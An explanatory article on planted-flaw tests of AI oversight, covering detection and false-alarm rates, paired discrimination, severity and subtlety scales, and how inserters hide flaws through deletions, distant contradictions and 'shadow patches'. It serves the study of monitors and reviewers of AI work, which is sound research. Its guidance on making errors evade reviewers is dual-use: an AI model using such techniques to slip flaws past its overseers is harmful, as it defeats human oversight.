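# Grading the subtlety and severity of planted flaws in tests of AI oversight

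## Why researchers plant flaws and what a detection rate measures

A planted-flaw test measures how well a checker finds mistakes. Researchers deliberately put an error into work they believe is sound, give the work to the checker and see whether the checker reports the error. The checker, or overseer, can be a person, an AI model or a team. The work can be almost anything that someone has to read before relying on it, such as a summary, a computer program, a scientific paper or the log of an AI agent placing orders in a hospital's records.

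Researchers plant flaws to test oversight of work that has no answer key. Suppose an overseer reads a thirteen-page astrophysics paper and reports six problems. To grade the overseer, a researcher needs to know how many of the six are real and how many other problems the overseer missed. Experts can check the six, given enough time. Counting the misses is much harder because it requires a complete list of the paper's problems, and compiling that list is the job the overseer was doing.

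AI developers meet this problem in training, where they rely on people to tell good output from bad. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, called it "scalable oversight", the problem of giving models useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Expert annotation is only a partial solution. According to Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are so expensive that most oversight studies have scored only whether a judge reached the right verdict on a solution. Such a score doesn't show whether a judge rejected a bad solution for a bad reason. In some fields, even expertise is not enough. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, built an AI system that audits studies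 of measures such as carbon prices. The true effect of a carbon price depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes.

Planting a flaw avoids these problems because the experimenter knows what the error is and where. Zhang and colleagues call this "local ground truth", meaning certainty about one spot in a document but not necessarily about the rest. The idea has started to spread from research to proposals for company practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI developers plant flaws, such as a backdoored code change, among their AI agents' work and publish the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss.

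### One test, step by step

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure to test twelve AI systems that review scientific papers.

They first chose 15 astrophysics papers that appeared on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from one day in July. Both dates are later than the training cutoff of every model tested, so the papers could not have been in any model's training data. Papers like these are only relatively sound. An AI checker that went through 2,500 published AI papers for *To Err Is Human* (2025) counted an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Tests on more structured work can be stricter about their starting material. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started from 1,260 runs in which AI agents looked up patient records and placed orders, and kept only the runs that passed both the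 benchmark's own grader and a tougher rule-based checker.

An AI model acting as inserter read the source text of each paper and proposed an edit, such as flipping the sign of a minor term in an equation or making percentages add up to more than 100. A program checked the edit, and the inserter tried again if the edit failed. Each paper received twelve flaws, four in each of three altered copies, so that no copy had many more errors than a real paper might.

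It is easy to make a planted flaw too obvious by accident. If an inserter changes a drug dose in an agent's order but leaves the old dose in the agent's closing message, the mismatch reveals the flaw, so Ghafouri updated the message as well. Zhang and colleagues reported that their first inserter added a sentence naming the flaw in the same phrases that a keyword search targeted, and the detection rate was 100%. After they switched to deleting or rewriting whole sections, the keyword search found 2 of 11 flaws.

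The experimenters then record each flaw, with its type and location, in an answer key. The overseers review the altered paper without seeing the key. In the simplest condition, they get a one-sentence request for a referee report. To score a review, Zubeldia and colleagues gave it and the answer key to three AI models from three companies, which voted on whether the review had found each planted flaw. When the panel was unsure, the case went through another round of judging that included the full paper.

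Every reviewer also read the unaltered paper as a clean control. Ghafouri added 60 control runs with harmless edits, such as a reordered field or an extra zero after a decimal, because an overseer might otherwise get credit just for noticing that someone had tampered with the text.

Most tests plant one flaw, or a few separate ones, which makes the overseer's job simpler than it is in practice. *Tampered ML* (2026), which had AI models judge the designs of machine-learning experiments, describes its accuracy figures as optimistic because real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses that no single edit captures.

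### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and paired discrimination

The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the overseer reports. In the astrophysics half of the peer-review test, it ranged from about 1% for a small open model to 71% for SKEPTHICAL, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves.

The false-alarm rate is how often the overseer reports a flaw that is not there. Studies measure it in two valid ways that can't be compared directly. Ghafouri measures the share of correct runs that a judge marks as faulty. Zubeldia and colleagues measure the share of a reviewer's complaints about clean papers that a panel finds clearly false. By the second measure, SKEPTHICAL scored 2.8% on the astrophysics papers, or three false complaints out of 106. Those complaints covered only 15 clean papers, so if the three false ones fell on different papers, a fifth of the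 clean papers drew a false alarm.

Paired discrimination is the rate at which an overseer flags flawed versions minus the rate at which it flags their clean controls. Equivalently, it is the share of pairs in which the overseer flags only the flawed version minus the share in which it flags only the clean control.

Suppose overseer A flags 90% of flawed items and 85% of clean ones, while overseer B flags 70% and 5%. With 100 pairs, the counts might look like this, though other splits would give the same rates.

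| Which versions the overseer flags | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 4 |
| Only the flawed version | 10 | 66 |
| Only the clean control | 5 | 1 |
| Neither | 5 | 29 |

Overseer A has a discrimination of 0.05 and overseer B has 0.65. A's detection rate is twenty points higher, but A is close to useless because it flags nearly everything, almost as often without the flaw as with it.

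Some real overseers behave like A. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested AI judges on the logs of a simulated customer-support agent, and a small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs and 100% of the clean ones. In the audit of policy studies by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 91% of the planted flaws but also raised an alarm at the same spot in the clean version 82% of the time, a difference of 9 percentage points. An older model, gpt-4o, flagged 75% of the flaws and raised false alarms 9% of the time, a difference of 66 points. The evidence for this comparison is limited, because all 33 flawed variants came from one short invented study, and the 82% represents nine false alarms on eleven questions about a single document.

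In one condition in Ghafouri's data, six AI judges saw only the agent's task and its final answer. The twelve most dangerous planted faults, mostly tenfold errors in drug doses, all left that answer unchanged, so the judges had no evidence of them. The judges still flagged 89% of those faults, but they also flagged 56% of all correct runs, and their paired discrimination on faults that leave the answer unchanged was −0.01. The detection rate alone would have made this look like a good safety check. When the judges could also see the agent's actions and the record system's replies, discrimination on such faults rose to about 0.8 and false alarms on correct runs fell to 7%.

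The subtraction has to go pair by pair because overseers flag some kinds of work more often than others, even when the work is clean. One of Mohammadi's judges, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, flagged between 0% and 76% of clean runs depending on the type of support case. If the planted flaws are mostly in the types of case that an overseer flags often anyway, the detection rate rises for reasons unrelated to the flaws, and subtracting the overall false-alarm rate will not remove the effect.

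Discrimination is the difference between two rates, so it doesn't show how high either one is. An overseer that flags 95% of flawed items and 30% of clean ones also scores 0.65, the same as overseer B. The two are not equivalent for whoever has to follow up the alarms, especially where most of the work is sound and most alarms are therefore false. It seems best to report both rates along with their difference.

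### Matching a comment to a flaw is itself a judgement

All of the above assumes that someone can tell whether the overseer found the flaw. This is easy when the overseer gives a yes-or-no verdict on a whole item, though a "yes" may rest on the wrong reason. A written review is harder to score. If the planted flaw is a flipped sign in an equation and the reviewer writes that the derivation in that section "needs checking", someone has to decide whether that counts as finding the flaw.

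The rule for matching complaints to errors can change a study's conclusion. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had an AI judge look for errors in 400 answers that another model had written from source passages. Human annotators had already marked 562 errors in the answers. (These errors arose in the writing and weren't planted, but the matching problem is the same.) The judge read each answer once with the source passages and once without. When a small model decided whether a complaint identified the marked error, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When a complaint counted if the text it quoted overlapped with the marked passage, the judge was credited with 95% without the source and 92% with it, so the benefit of seeing the source vanished. Without the source, the judge had quoted so much of each answer that its quotations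 covered nearly every error, whether or not its complaints were about those errors.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, combine the two rules by requiring a comment to quote the altered passage and then having a model check that it describes the planted error. Kumar and colleagues test their matcher by pairing reviews with errors from unrelated items, and it wrongly gave credit in 3 of 598 such pairs. The matcher therefore rarely credits unrelated errors, but when a second model repeated the matching on one set of news summaries, it credited about 20 percentage points fewer complaints than the first.

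AI matchers agree with each other fairly well on planted flaws. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the three-model panel was unanimous on 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and agreement scores between judges ranged from 0.90 to 0.93. The scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when judges had to decide whether a complaint about a clean paper was false. The drop makes sense because the answer key covers only the planted flaw, so researchers have nothing to check other complaints against. False-alarm rates for long written reviews therefore deserve less trust than the detection rates reported with them.

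A reviewer can also raise its detection rate just by making more complaints. One that objected to every sentence of a paper would match every planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), systems made between 125 and 704 comments on the same ten papers, and those that caught more planted errors generally commented more. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how much of the lead was skill. Pooling several readings of the same work has a similar effect, which is why *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives a false-positive rate beside every detection figure. Long lists of complaints also burden the people who read them. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a public reviewing tool, users who voted comments down complained mostly about false positives and nitpicks.

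### From misleading summaries to the present tests

Software engineers have seeded programs with known defects for about half a century to find out whether their tests would catch them. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI brought the idea to the oversight of language models. They asked hired labellers to summarise some aspect of a text honestly, and then to write a second, misleading summary that was clearly wrong but took time to expose. The writer also recorded the intended criticism, usually just one. Other labellers then criticised the summaries, and some of them were given eight machine-written criticisms to use or ignore. Finally, the writer of each misleading summary checked whether the critics had found the intended flaw and judged which of their other criticisms were valid.

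Labellers with the model's help found the intended flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without it. That is about two-thirds more often, though the paper gives the increase as 50%. The labellers with help also wrote longer lists, which raises the worry about list length. In the validity check, though, the writers accepted 71% of their criticisms, close to the 73% accepted from labellers without help. The study had no clean control in the sense used here. The nearest equivalent was the honest summary, which was a different text rather than the same text without the flaw. OpenAI later applied the approach to code in its work on CriticGPT, a model that criticises programs, by having people insert bugs.

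The instructions to the 2022 labellers asked for flaws that were both severe and hard to find. If they had asked for obvious flaws, the 27% and the 45% would surely have been higher, even with the same labellers and model. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers falsified some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had education experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the false ratings, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so the 44% average depends on which sizes the researchers chose to plant.

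The choice of which flaws to plant can determine the detection rate. An overseer that catches every obvious flaw and no subtle one scores 80% on a test with four obvious flaws for every subtle one, and 20% on a test with four subtle flaws for every obvious one. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which flaws were planted.

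## Hard to see and important are different properties

The meaning of a detection rate depends mostly on the subtlety and severity of the planted flaws. Subtlety is how hard a flaw is to notice, and severity is how much harm follows if the overseer misses it and someone uses the work. A flaw can have either property without the other.

In an invented report on a drug trial, a company gave a new drug to 300 patients and a placebo to another 300. In the results table, 120 of 240 patients on the drug recovered (50%), against 120 of 300 on the placebo (40%). The heading above the table reads "Resutls". The share of women in the placebo group, 95 of 300, is given as 0.316 but should round to 0.317. Just below a table with 21 cases of liver damage on the drug and 2 on the placebo, the authors conclude that the drug is no more harmful to the liver than the placebo. According to a footnote, the company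 left 60 patients out of the drug group "following outcome review". None of the 60 had recovered. If they are included, 120 of 300 patients recovered on the drug, the same as on the placebo, and the benefit disappears.

| | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Misspelt heading | Conclusion about liver damage contradicts the table |
| Subtle | Rounding slip in the third decimal | 60 patients excluded after their outcomes were known, disclosed in a footnote |

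An experimenter who planted only the misspelling and the exclusions would find that overseers catch minor flaws and miss severe ones. With only the rounding slip and the false conclusion, the same overseers would seem to do the opposite. Neither test would show much about how overseers treat severity, because the flaws in each test also differ in subtlety.

### Subtlety depends on the overseer, severity on the use

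A flaw's subtlety depends on the overseer's knowledge, time, tools and evidence, so it can change even when the flaw does not. A short script that recomputes every fraction in the trial report makes the rounding slip obvious. A trial statistician may read the footnotes first, because dropping patients after the fact is a well-known way to make a treatment look better than it is.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much audit conditions affect the share of bugs a model finds. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, all present in the code at the start of that period. These bugs occurred naturally, but the same reasoning applies to planted flaws. Claude Sonnet 5 found 0.6% of the bugs when it audited each project in a single session, and 7.9% when the researchers split the projects into small groups of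 files and supplied background on each project. More reasoning also helped. GPT-5.6 Luna found 5.3% at its lowest effort setting and 17.3% at its highest. It made more than three times as many complaints at the highest setting, but the share that matched a known bug did not fall (6.5% at the lowest setting and 7.1% at the highest), so it wasn't just guessing more freely.

How hard a flaw is to see also depends on the reviewer's tools. The agents in that study mostly read code, whereas users see what the software does. Bugs that can only be noticed by looking at the output made up 3.8% of the maintainers' fixes but only 0.7% of the agents' findings. Overlapping chart labels, for example, are obvious to anyone who opens the chart but can be very hard to spot in the source code.

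In the extreme case, a judge lacks the evidence needed to detect a flaw. When Ghafouri's AI judges saw only an agent's task and final answer, they had no way to detect faults that left the answer unchanged. Calling such faults subtle for those judges would be misleading, since no amount of care would have revealed them.

Subtlety is also different from how hard a flaw is to fix. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases in which a change to an open-source program introduced a defect that a later change repaired. When they gave AI agents the original tasks, the agents on average finished the task and avoided the defect in 14.8% of cases. The success rate rose to 91.2% once the researchers described the defect to them, so most of the failures came from not thinking of the problem rather than from being unable to handle it.

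Severity depends on the flaw and how people use the work, not on the overseer. The 60 missing patients matter a great deal if a regulator relies on the report to license the drug, but hardly at all if a historian only wants to know which hospitals took part. Severity also depends on later safeguards, so a wrong dose is more dangerous when a nurse measures it by hand than when pharmacy software blocks anything above the maximum.

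### How researchers build severity scales

Most scales have a few levels, each with a written description. The severity scale that Paina and colleagues gave their agents has four. A critical bug loses or corrupts data, breaches security or crashes the program on inputs that occur in normal use. A high-severity bug gives users wrong results under common conditions, a medium one does so only in edge cases, and a low one has little practical effect. Agents that can't decide between two adjacent levels are told to choose the lower one.

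How hard the bug is to find does not affect its rating on this scale. The instructions also call for a separate rating of the agent's confidence that the bug is real, and warn against letting one rating influence the other. Confidence differs from subtlety too, since the rounding slip is hard to notice but anyone who notices it can be certain of it. The scale measures impact almost entirely, but how often the bug occurs also affects its level. For example, a crash that only a deliberately hostile input can trigger is rated high, not critical.

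Patel and colleagues instead have an AI judge answer questions about each defect, with a quotation to support each answer. A fixed rule, rather than the judge, then turns the answers into a level. The judge decides what the defect does to the user ("impact"), how common the setup that triggers it is ("reach"), and whether the user sees an error or silently gets a wrong result.

| Impact | Common setup | Niche setup | Rare combination |
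|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting data corruption, data loss or security bypass | Critical | Major | Major |
| Wrong or missing output | Major | Major if silent, otherwise minor | Minor |
| Slower, noisier or cosmetic | Minor | Minor | Minor |

Silence changes the severity level in only one cell of the table, where the output is wrong and the setup is niche. The short definitions in the body of the paper give silence a bigger role, describing major defects as ones that silently misbehave for most users. The table is the better guide because it produced the labels. It also lets two people who disagree about a defect's level see whether they disagree about the impact, the reach or the silence.

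Every scale also has to settle whether severity means the worst possible outcome or the usual one, and the two can differ a lot. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*) had two teams at English hospitals list what could go wrong with two antibiotics and score the severity of each failure from 1 to 10. Most scores fell between 5 and 7, but the staff who had reported matching incidents in the hospitals' own database had rated every one as "no harm" or "minor harm". Shebl and colleagues suggest that the reporters had seen what happened to the patient, while the teams may have been imagining the worst. Reported incidents are not a random sample, so the database ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. But researchers could disagree in the same way about a planted dose error, which one might label critical for the worst it could do and another minor for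 what usually follows.

### Multiplying the two together

The teams in that study used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that hospitals adopted from the aerospace and car industries. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail and scores each failure on three scales, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the consequences are, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how hard it is to catch in time. The team then multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000 and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

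Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has treated severity and detectability as separate concepts for decades, and its detection score is close to what subtlety means in a planted-flaw test. The main difference is that an FMEA team estimates detectability in advance, whereas a test measures it. The test doesn't need FMEA's third score, occurrence, because the experimenter decides how often each flaw appears.

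Multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and detection can give a dangerous fault and a minor one the same result. Quality Digest (2020) compares two faults in a factory. One can kill a customer, but inspection catches nearly all the faulty parts. Its scores are 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The other is a minor annoyance that inspection almost never catches, with scores of 3, 8 and 10. Each set multiplies to 240. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, gives a similar pair from the car industry's manual, in which a safety hazard that occurs without warning and a flaw in a car's finish both score 360.

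The arithmetic is also unsound. The scores are rankings, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and their product has no clear meaning. Wheeler called the result "nonsense squared". Shebl and colleagues show how erratic it can be. A failure with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 8 has a product of 192, and so does one with severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

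Wheeler's alternative is to write the scores side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, and sort by the code. This keeps the information, but a reader of his column pointed out a drawback. A failure coded 811 ranks ahead of one coded 799, which is slightly less severe but far more common and far harder to catch.

Another reader made what seems to me the best case for multiplying, which is that nothing is wrong with multiplying real quantities.

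The expected loss from a failure is the harm it would do, times the probability that it happens, times the probability that nobody catches it. A planted-flaw test can supply the last factor as a miss rate, but only if the experimenter hasn't already counted that probability in a severity label.

In 2019 AIAG, a US car-industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the product of the three scores with tables that assign a priority to each combination of scores (AIAG, 2019). According to Quality Digest, the tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Some work outside the car industry still multiplies the scores, such as *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen*, a hospital study of how tissue samples travel from the operating theatre to the laboratory.

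### Should a silent failure count as more severe?

The argument for counting silence toward severity is that an unnoticed fault does harm for longer. When a program crashes, users complain and someone fixes it, but if it returns wrong totals without an error, people may act on them for months. The defects that Patel and colleagues collected survived for a median of 88 days before repair, and one lasted 1,215 days. In the trial report, the first careful reader would probably catch the false claim about liver damage, while the missing patients could affect prescriptions for years.

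Rating silent flaws as more severe because they are silent counts the same property twice if the experiment also measures detection. If overseers miss these flaws more often because they are silent, the experimenter will find that overseers miss severe flaws more often, and part of that finding will come from the labelling.

The results of Patel and colleagues show how this could happen. Ten of their eleven models did worse on silent defects than on loud ones, and nine did worse on major and critical defects than on minor ones. Claude Opus 5 finished the task and avoided the defect 32.5% of the time when the defect was loud and 19.4% when it was silent. The rates were 33.7% for minor defects and 18.6% for major and critical ones. Silence may explain part of the severity gap, though the overlap could be small because silence affects only one cell of their rule for assigning severity. They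 report both splits, which at least lets readers see the problem.

The dispute is easier to resolve once it is clear who fails to notice the flaw. Patel and colleagues ask whether a user sees an error when the program runs, whereas subtlety is about whether the overseer sees the flaw during the check. These often differ. A minus sign where a plus should be can give users wrong totals without any error message, yet a code reviewer may spot it in seconds. A crash that happens only on 29 February is obvious to users but easy to miss when reading the code. Whether later users notice a flaw affects how long the harm lasts, so it can reasonably count as part of severity, but how hard the flaw is for the overseer to notice cannot.

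Subtlety and severity do overlap when the users are also the overseers. In *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) team gave a dangerous failure a severity of 10 if it came without warning and 9 if it came with one, then separately scored how hard it would be to detect. Ward staff are likely to detect a failure because of the warning, so its absence would often raise both scores. The safest practice is to record separately whether each flaw gives a warning, and to leave this out of the severity label when studying how severity affects detection.

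### When one label covers both

Some tests record only one of the two properties. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and presentation scripts and labelled each as critical, major or minor, with no scale for subtlety. The AI reviewers caught more of the critical errors than of the minor ones, but this may be because they concentrate on what matters or because the critical errors were easier to see. Other tests use confusing terms. In one benchmark for AI peer review, the "severity" levels run from subtle to blatant.

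Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested AI models on 2,269 code-review tasks and recorded a type and a severity for every defect. They report that the models were more likely to miss "semantically complex or low-salience defects". Salience normally means how much something stands out, but they graded severity. The models may have failed to detect these defects, or they may have detected them and left them out as too minor to report.

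The distinction matters because an overseer has to do two things before it gets credit. It has to notice the flaw and then decide to report it. If it never reports a flaw it hasn't noticed, then:

detection rate = chance of noticing × chance of reporting what it noticed

A reviewer might notice the misspelt heading 95% of the time but mention it in only 10% of those cases, because it doesn't matter. The same reviewer might notice the excluded patients only 10% of the time but report them in 95% of those cases. Both flaws then have a detection rate of 9.5%, so they look equally hard to see. More time or better tools might help the reviewer notice the exclusions, but the low rate for the typo reflects good judgement.

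An overseer may notice a small flaw and not report it. Paina and colleagues told their agents not to report style issues, and users of the reviewing tool that Nguyen and colleagues ran complained about nitpicks, so developers have good reason to make their reviewers not mention small problems. An experimenter who plants small flaws should tell the overseer what is worth reporting, or ask it to list everything it noticed with a severity rating for each item. The experimenter could also point to the spot after the review and ask whether the overseer had seen a problem there, although both people and models may say yes when they hadn't.

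### Hard cases

Deleting one character turns a dose of "5.0 mg" into "50 mg". The size of the edit doesn't determine how subtle or how severe the flaw is. A pharmacist who knows that nobody takes more than 10 mg will see the error immediately, but a reader without that knowledge can catch it only if the right dose appears elsewhere in the document. The severity depends on whether the number is in a prescription or in a paragraph about the drug's history. In *EduPanel*, experts caught larger errors more often, but "larger" meant further from the true rating. The dose error is large by that measure, because the wrong dose is ten times the right one.

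Omissions are harder to grade. If the trial report had left out the liver data, no sentence in it would be wrong. The flaw would be just as severe, because a doctor who relied on the report would still harm patients. But its subtlety would depend almost entirely on whether the overseer knew what the report should contain. A checklist of required contents, or a copy of the trial's original plan, could make the omission obvious.

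Experts miss omissions too. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied did not list skipped doses among the possible failures, yet skipped doses accounted for 7 of the 22 relevant incidents in the database. When Song's model reviewed each piece of work in a fresh session, it caught 19% of the errors of missing content and 48% of the factual errors. Song's scoring rule gave credit for naming a line close to the error, which may have lowered the score for omissions because they have no line of their own. In the study by Paina and colleagues, code that failed to handle a supported type of input made up 18.0% of the bugs that maintainers fixed and 7.7% of those that agents reported. However, the agents reported relatively more cases of another omission, forgetting to reset stored values. Paina and colleagues make omissions scorable by describing each one as a missing check and attaching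 it to the place where the check belongs.

Some flaws are harmless on their own but serious in combination. If a dosing table omits the unit for body weight, nothing goes wrong at a clinic where everyone works in kilograms. If the table gives the unit but the clinic's new form records weight in pounds, against the rules, staff notice the mismatch and convert. With both flaws at once, staff read pounds as kilograms and give every patient about 2.2 times the right dose. The severity of this combination can't be found by adding the two flaws' separate ratings, which would both be minor.

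A known weakness of FMEA is that it can miss failures that involve more than one component. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance, its main use is to check that no single component failure can be catastrophic. Software has the same problem when two pieces of code make different assumptions about each other. Paina and colleagues told their agents to report such bugs even when neither piece looks wrong on its own, and ranked them among the most valuable findings.

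In a planted-flaw test, it makes sense to treat the pair as one flaw with one severity rating, but the experimenter then has to decide what counts as finding it. Paina and colleagues treat two bug reports as the same if a single fix would resolve both. By that rule, a reviewer who merely asks for the missing unit gets full credit, since adding the unit removes the danger. That seems right if the test is about preventing harm. If it is about understanding the work, the reviewer should also have to explain how the two flaws combine. A reviewer who notices the missing unit but leaves it out of the review as trivial has made a real mistake, unlike one who leaves out the misspelt heading, but the score sheet will show the same blank for both.

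## Setting how hard a flaw is to see when it is written

An inserter can make a flaw harder to see by changing the flaw itself, the text around it or what the overseer has to work with. The table shows six ways to do this with the invented trial report.

| What varies | Sound version | Easier to see | Harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | "120 of 300 placebo patients recovered (40%)" | "(4%)" | "(41%)" |
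| Where the conflict lies | "600 patients, 300 in each of two groups" | "600 patients, 200 in each of two groups" | "500 patients, 250 in each of two groups", while a table ten pages later has 300 per group |
| Insertion or deletion | "Nurses assessed recovery without knowing who took the drug" | "Nurses who knew who took the drug assessed recovery" | No sentence about who assessed recovery |
| Agreement with the surrounding text | "10 mg a day" in the methods and the summary | "100 mg" in the methods only | "100 mg" in both, while an appendix still lists one 10 mg tablet a day |
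| Length of the document | "12 patients withdrew", as in the table | "2 patients withdrew", in a two-page summary | The same error in a 200-page submission |
| Evidence the overseer may consult | "Two patients died" | "No patients died", and the overseer has the hospital records | The same error, and the overseer has only the report |

An error's size is how far the wrong value is from the right one, not how many characters change. The experts in *EduPanel* caught four-point errors almost twice as often as two-point ones. But smaller errors usually do less harm, so an experimenter who shrinks flaws to make them subtler also makes them less severe, and can't tell afterwards which change affected the detection rate.

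Inserters often split a flaw between distant passages so that neither looks wrong alone. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) uses sixteen such contradictions in four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence. Each document also has a clean control. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) tests how well AI models read whole academic papers. Its instructions to the inserter ask for more than two small edits per error, on different pages or in different paragraphs, and favour errors that make a reader check one section against another, such as the methods against the results.

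Placing the two halves of a contradiction further apart may make it harder to see. In *DocScope* (2026), which tests models on questions about long documents, accuracy fell substantially as the pages holding the evidence lay further apart. But *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) suggests that the bigger obstacle is thinking to make the comparison. AI reviewers pointed out a contradiction between a paper's text and one of its figures 23% of the time. Two changes that named the figure raised the rate to 44% and 54%. When the image was instead moved to the part of the page containing the contradictory sentence, the rate was 22%. The experiment moved images only within a page, so longer distances could still have an effect. Still, an inserter who wants a hard flaw may do better to choose a comparison that the overseer has no reason to make than to add pages between the two halves.

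An overseer built to make such comparisons does somewhat better. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained an AI reviewer to log a paper's claims and check them against other sections. The reviewer found 27% of planted logical errors, while the best rival system found 21%.

An inserter may also have to edit the text around a flaw so that it doesn't reveal the flaw, as Ghafouri did with the agent's closing message. The instructions in *Not Search, But Scan* call such an edit a "shadow patch". In *FLAWS*, a set of 713 machine-learning papers with planted errors, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) likewise let the inserter rewrite several passages to support one error.

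Each extra edit also removes evidence of the flaw. If an inserter changed the dose to 100 mg everywhere, including the appendix, the trial report would be consistent, and only an overseer with outside knowledge could detect the error. The inserters for *FLAWS* and *Not Search, But Scan* therefore had to write errors that a reader could confirm from the paper alone. In *SciReview*, where domain experts write the errors, the rules exclude both falsehoods that the text gives no evidence against and errors that make the text incoherent.

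Flaws are harder to find in longer material. Paina and colleagues' agents found far more bugs when they audited a few files at a time, although they also had more background on the project in those audits. Position matters too. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models detected errors in financial documents best near the end and worst in the middle. An inserter should therefore spread flaws of every subtlety level across the whole document, or the effect of position will look like an effect of subtlety.

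The experimenter, not the inserter, decides what evidence the overseer may consult, and this can affect how hard a flaw is to see more than anything in the text does. Ghafouri's judges, for example, went from guessing to catching most faults as they saw more of the agent's record. A subtlety label therefore means little without a list of the evidence the overseer could consult.

### A test that was too easy at first

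Deleting text can make a planted flaw harder to see, as Litvak found while building a test of AI peer review. Working with Claude, he drew up 62 categories of error for experimental psychology, from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten open-access papers. The first version was useless because general-purpose AI models caught nearly all of the errors, which were too basic. Litvak made the test harder over several rounds, mainly by deleting text as well as altering it. He removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs from one paper, and from another he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, without which a reader can't judge the results.

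Litvak ran eleven systems on the final papers between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most errors, 71 of 100, and a commercial service called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Another commercial service, Refine.ink, caught 57 and cost about $50 a paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5. Of the errors GPT-5.5 missed, Refine.ink caught more than any other system did.

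The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and all eleven systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from differences between systems.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statements that the researchers had pre-registered the study, publishing their plan before collecting data, and had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

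Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the detection rate for omissions is unknown. He changed the errors over several rounds, so it is unclear how much of the extra difficulty came from deletion. He spot-checked the errors rather than verifying all 100 by hand, and did not measure false alarms. He spread the errors evenly over his categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers, though he suggests estimating this from how often reviewers miss each kind.

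### Why omissions are hard to find

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find missing text under very favourable conditions. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave each model both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or names a line that is still there.

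The best of fourteen models averaged 71% at identifying what had been removed, with 95% on number sequences but only 31% on code. To check whether the format caused the low scores, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines. Three models found nearly all the insertions in poems and scored at least 86% on code. Their scores on omissions were about 57 points lower on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for planted-flaw tests, where the inserter typically deletes one sentence.

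Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, because a deleted line leaves no text to relate. When they put a placeholder at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker that shows where text is missing would help any reader.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, give a reason why missing entries in an answer key are harder to detect than wrong ones, and it doesn't depend on how models work. A reviewer can check a wrong entry because it is on the page, but to notice a missing one, the reviewer has to work out what the whole key should contain, which is as much work as writing it. The models they tested detected wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a comparison that subtracted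 false alarms on clean keys, the rates were 0.30 for added entries and 0.09 for missing ones, and the 0.09 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The problem matters in medicine, where AI scribes now listen to consultations and write the notes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences in which clinicians found rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for invented content.

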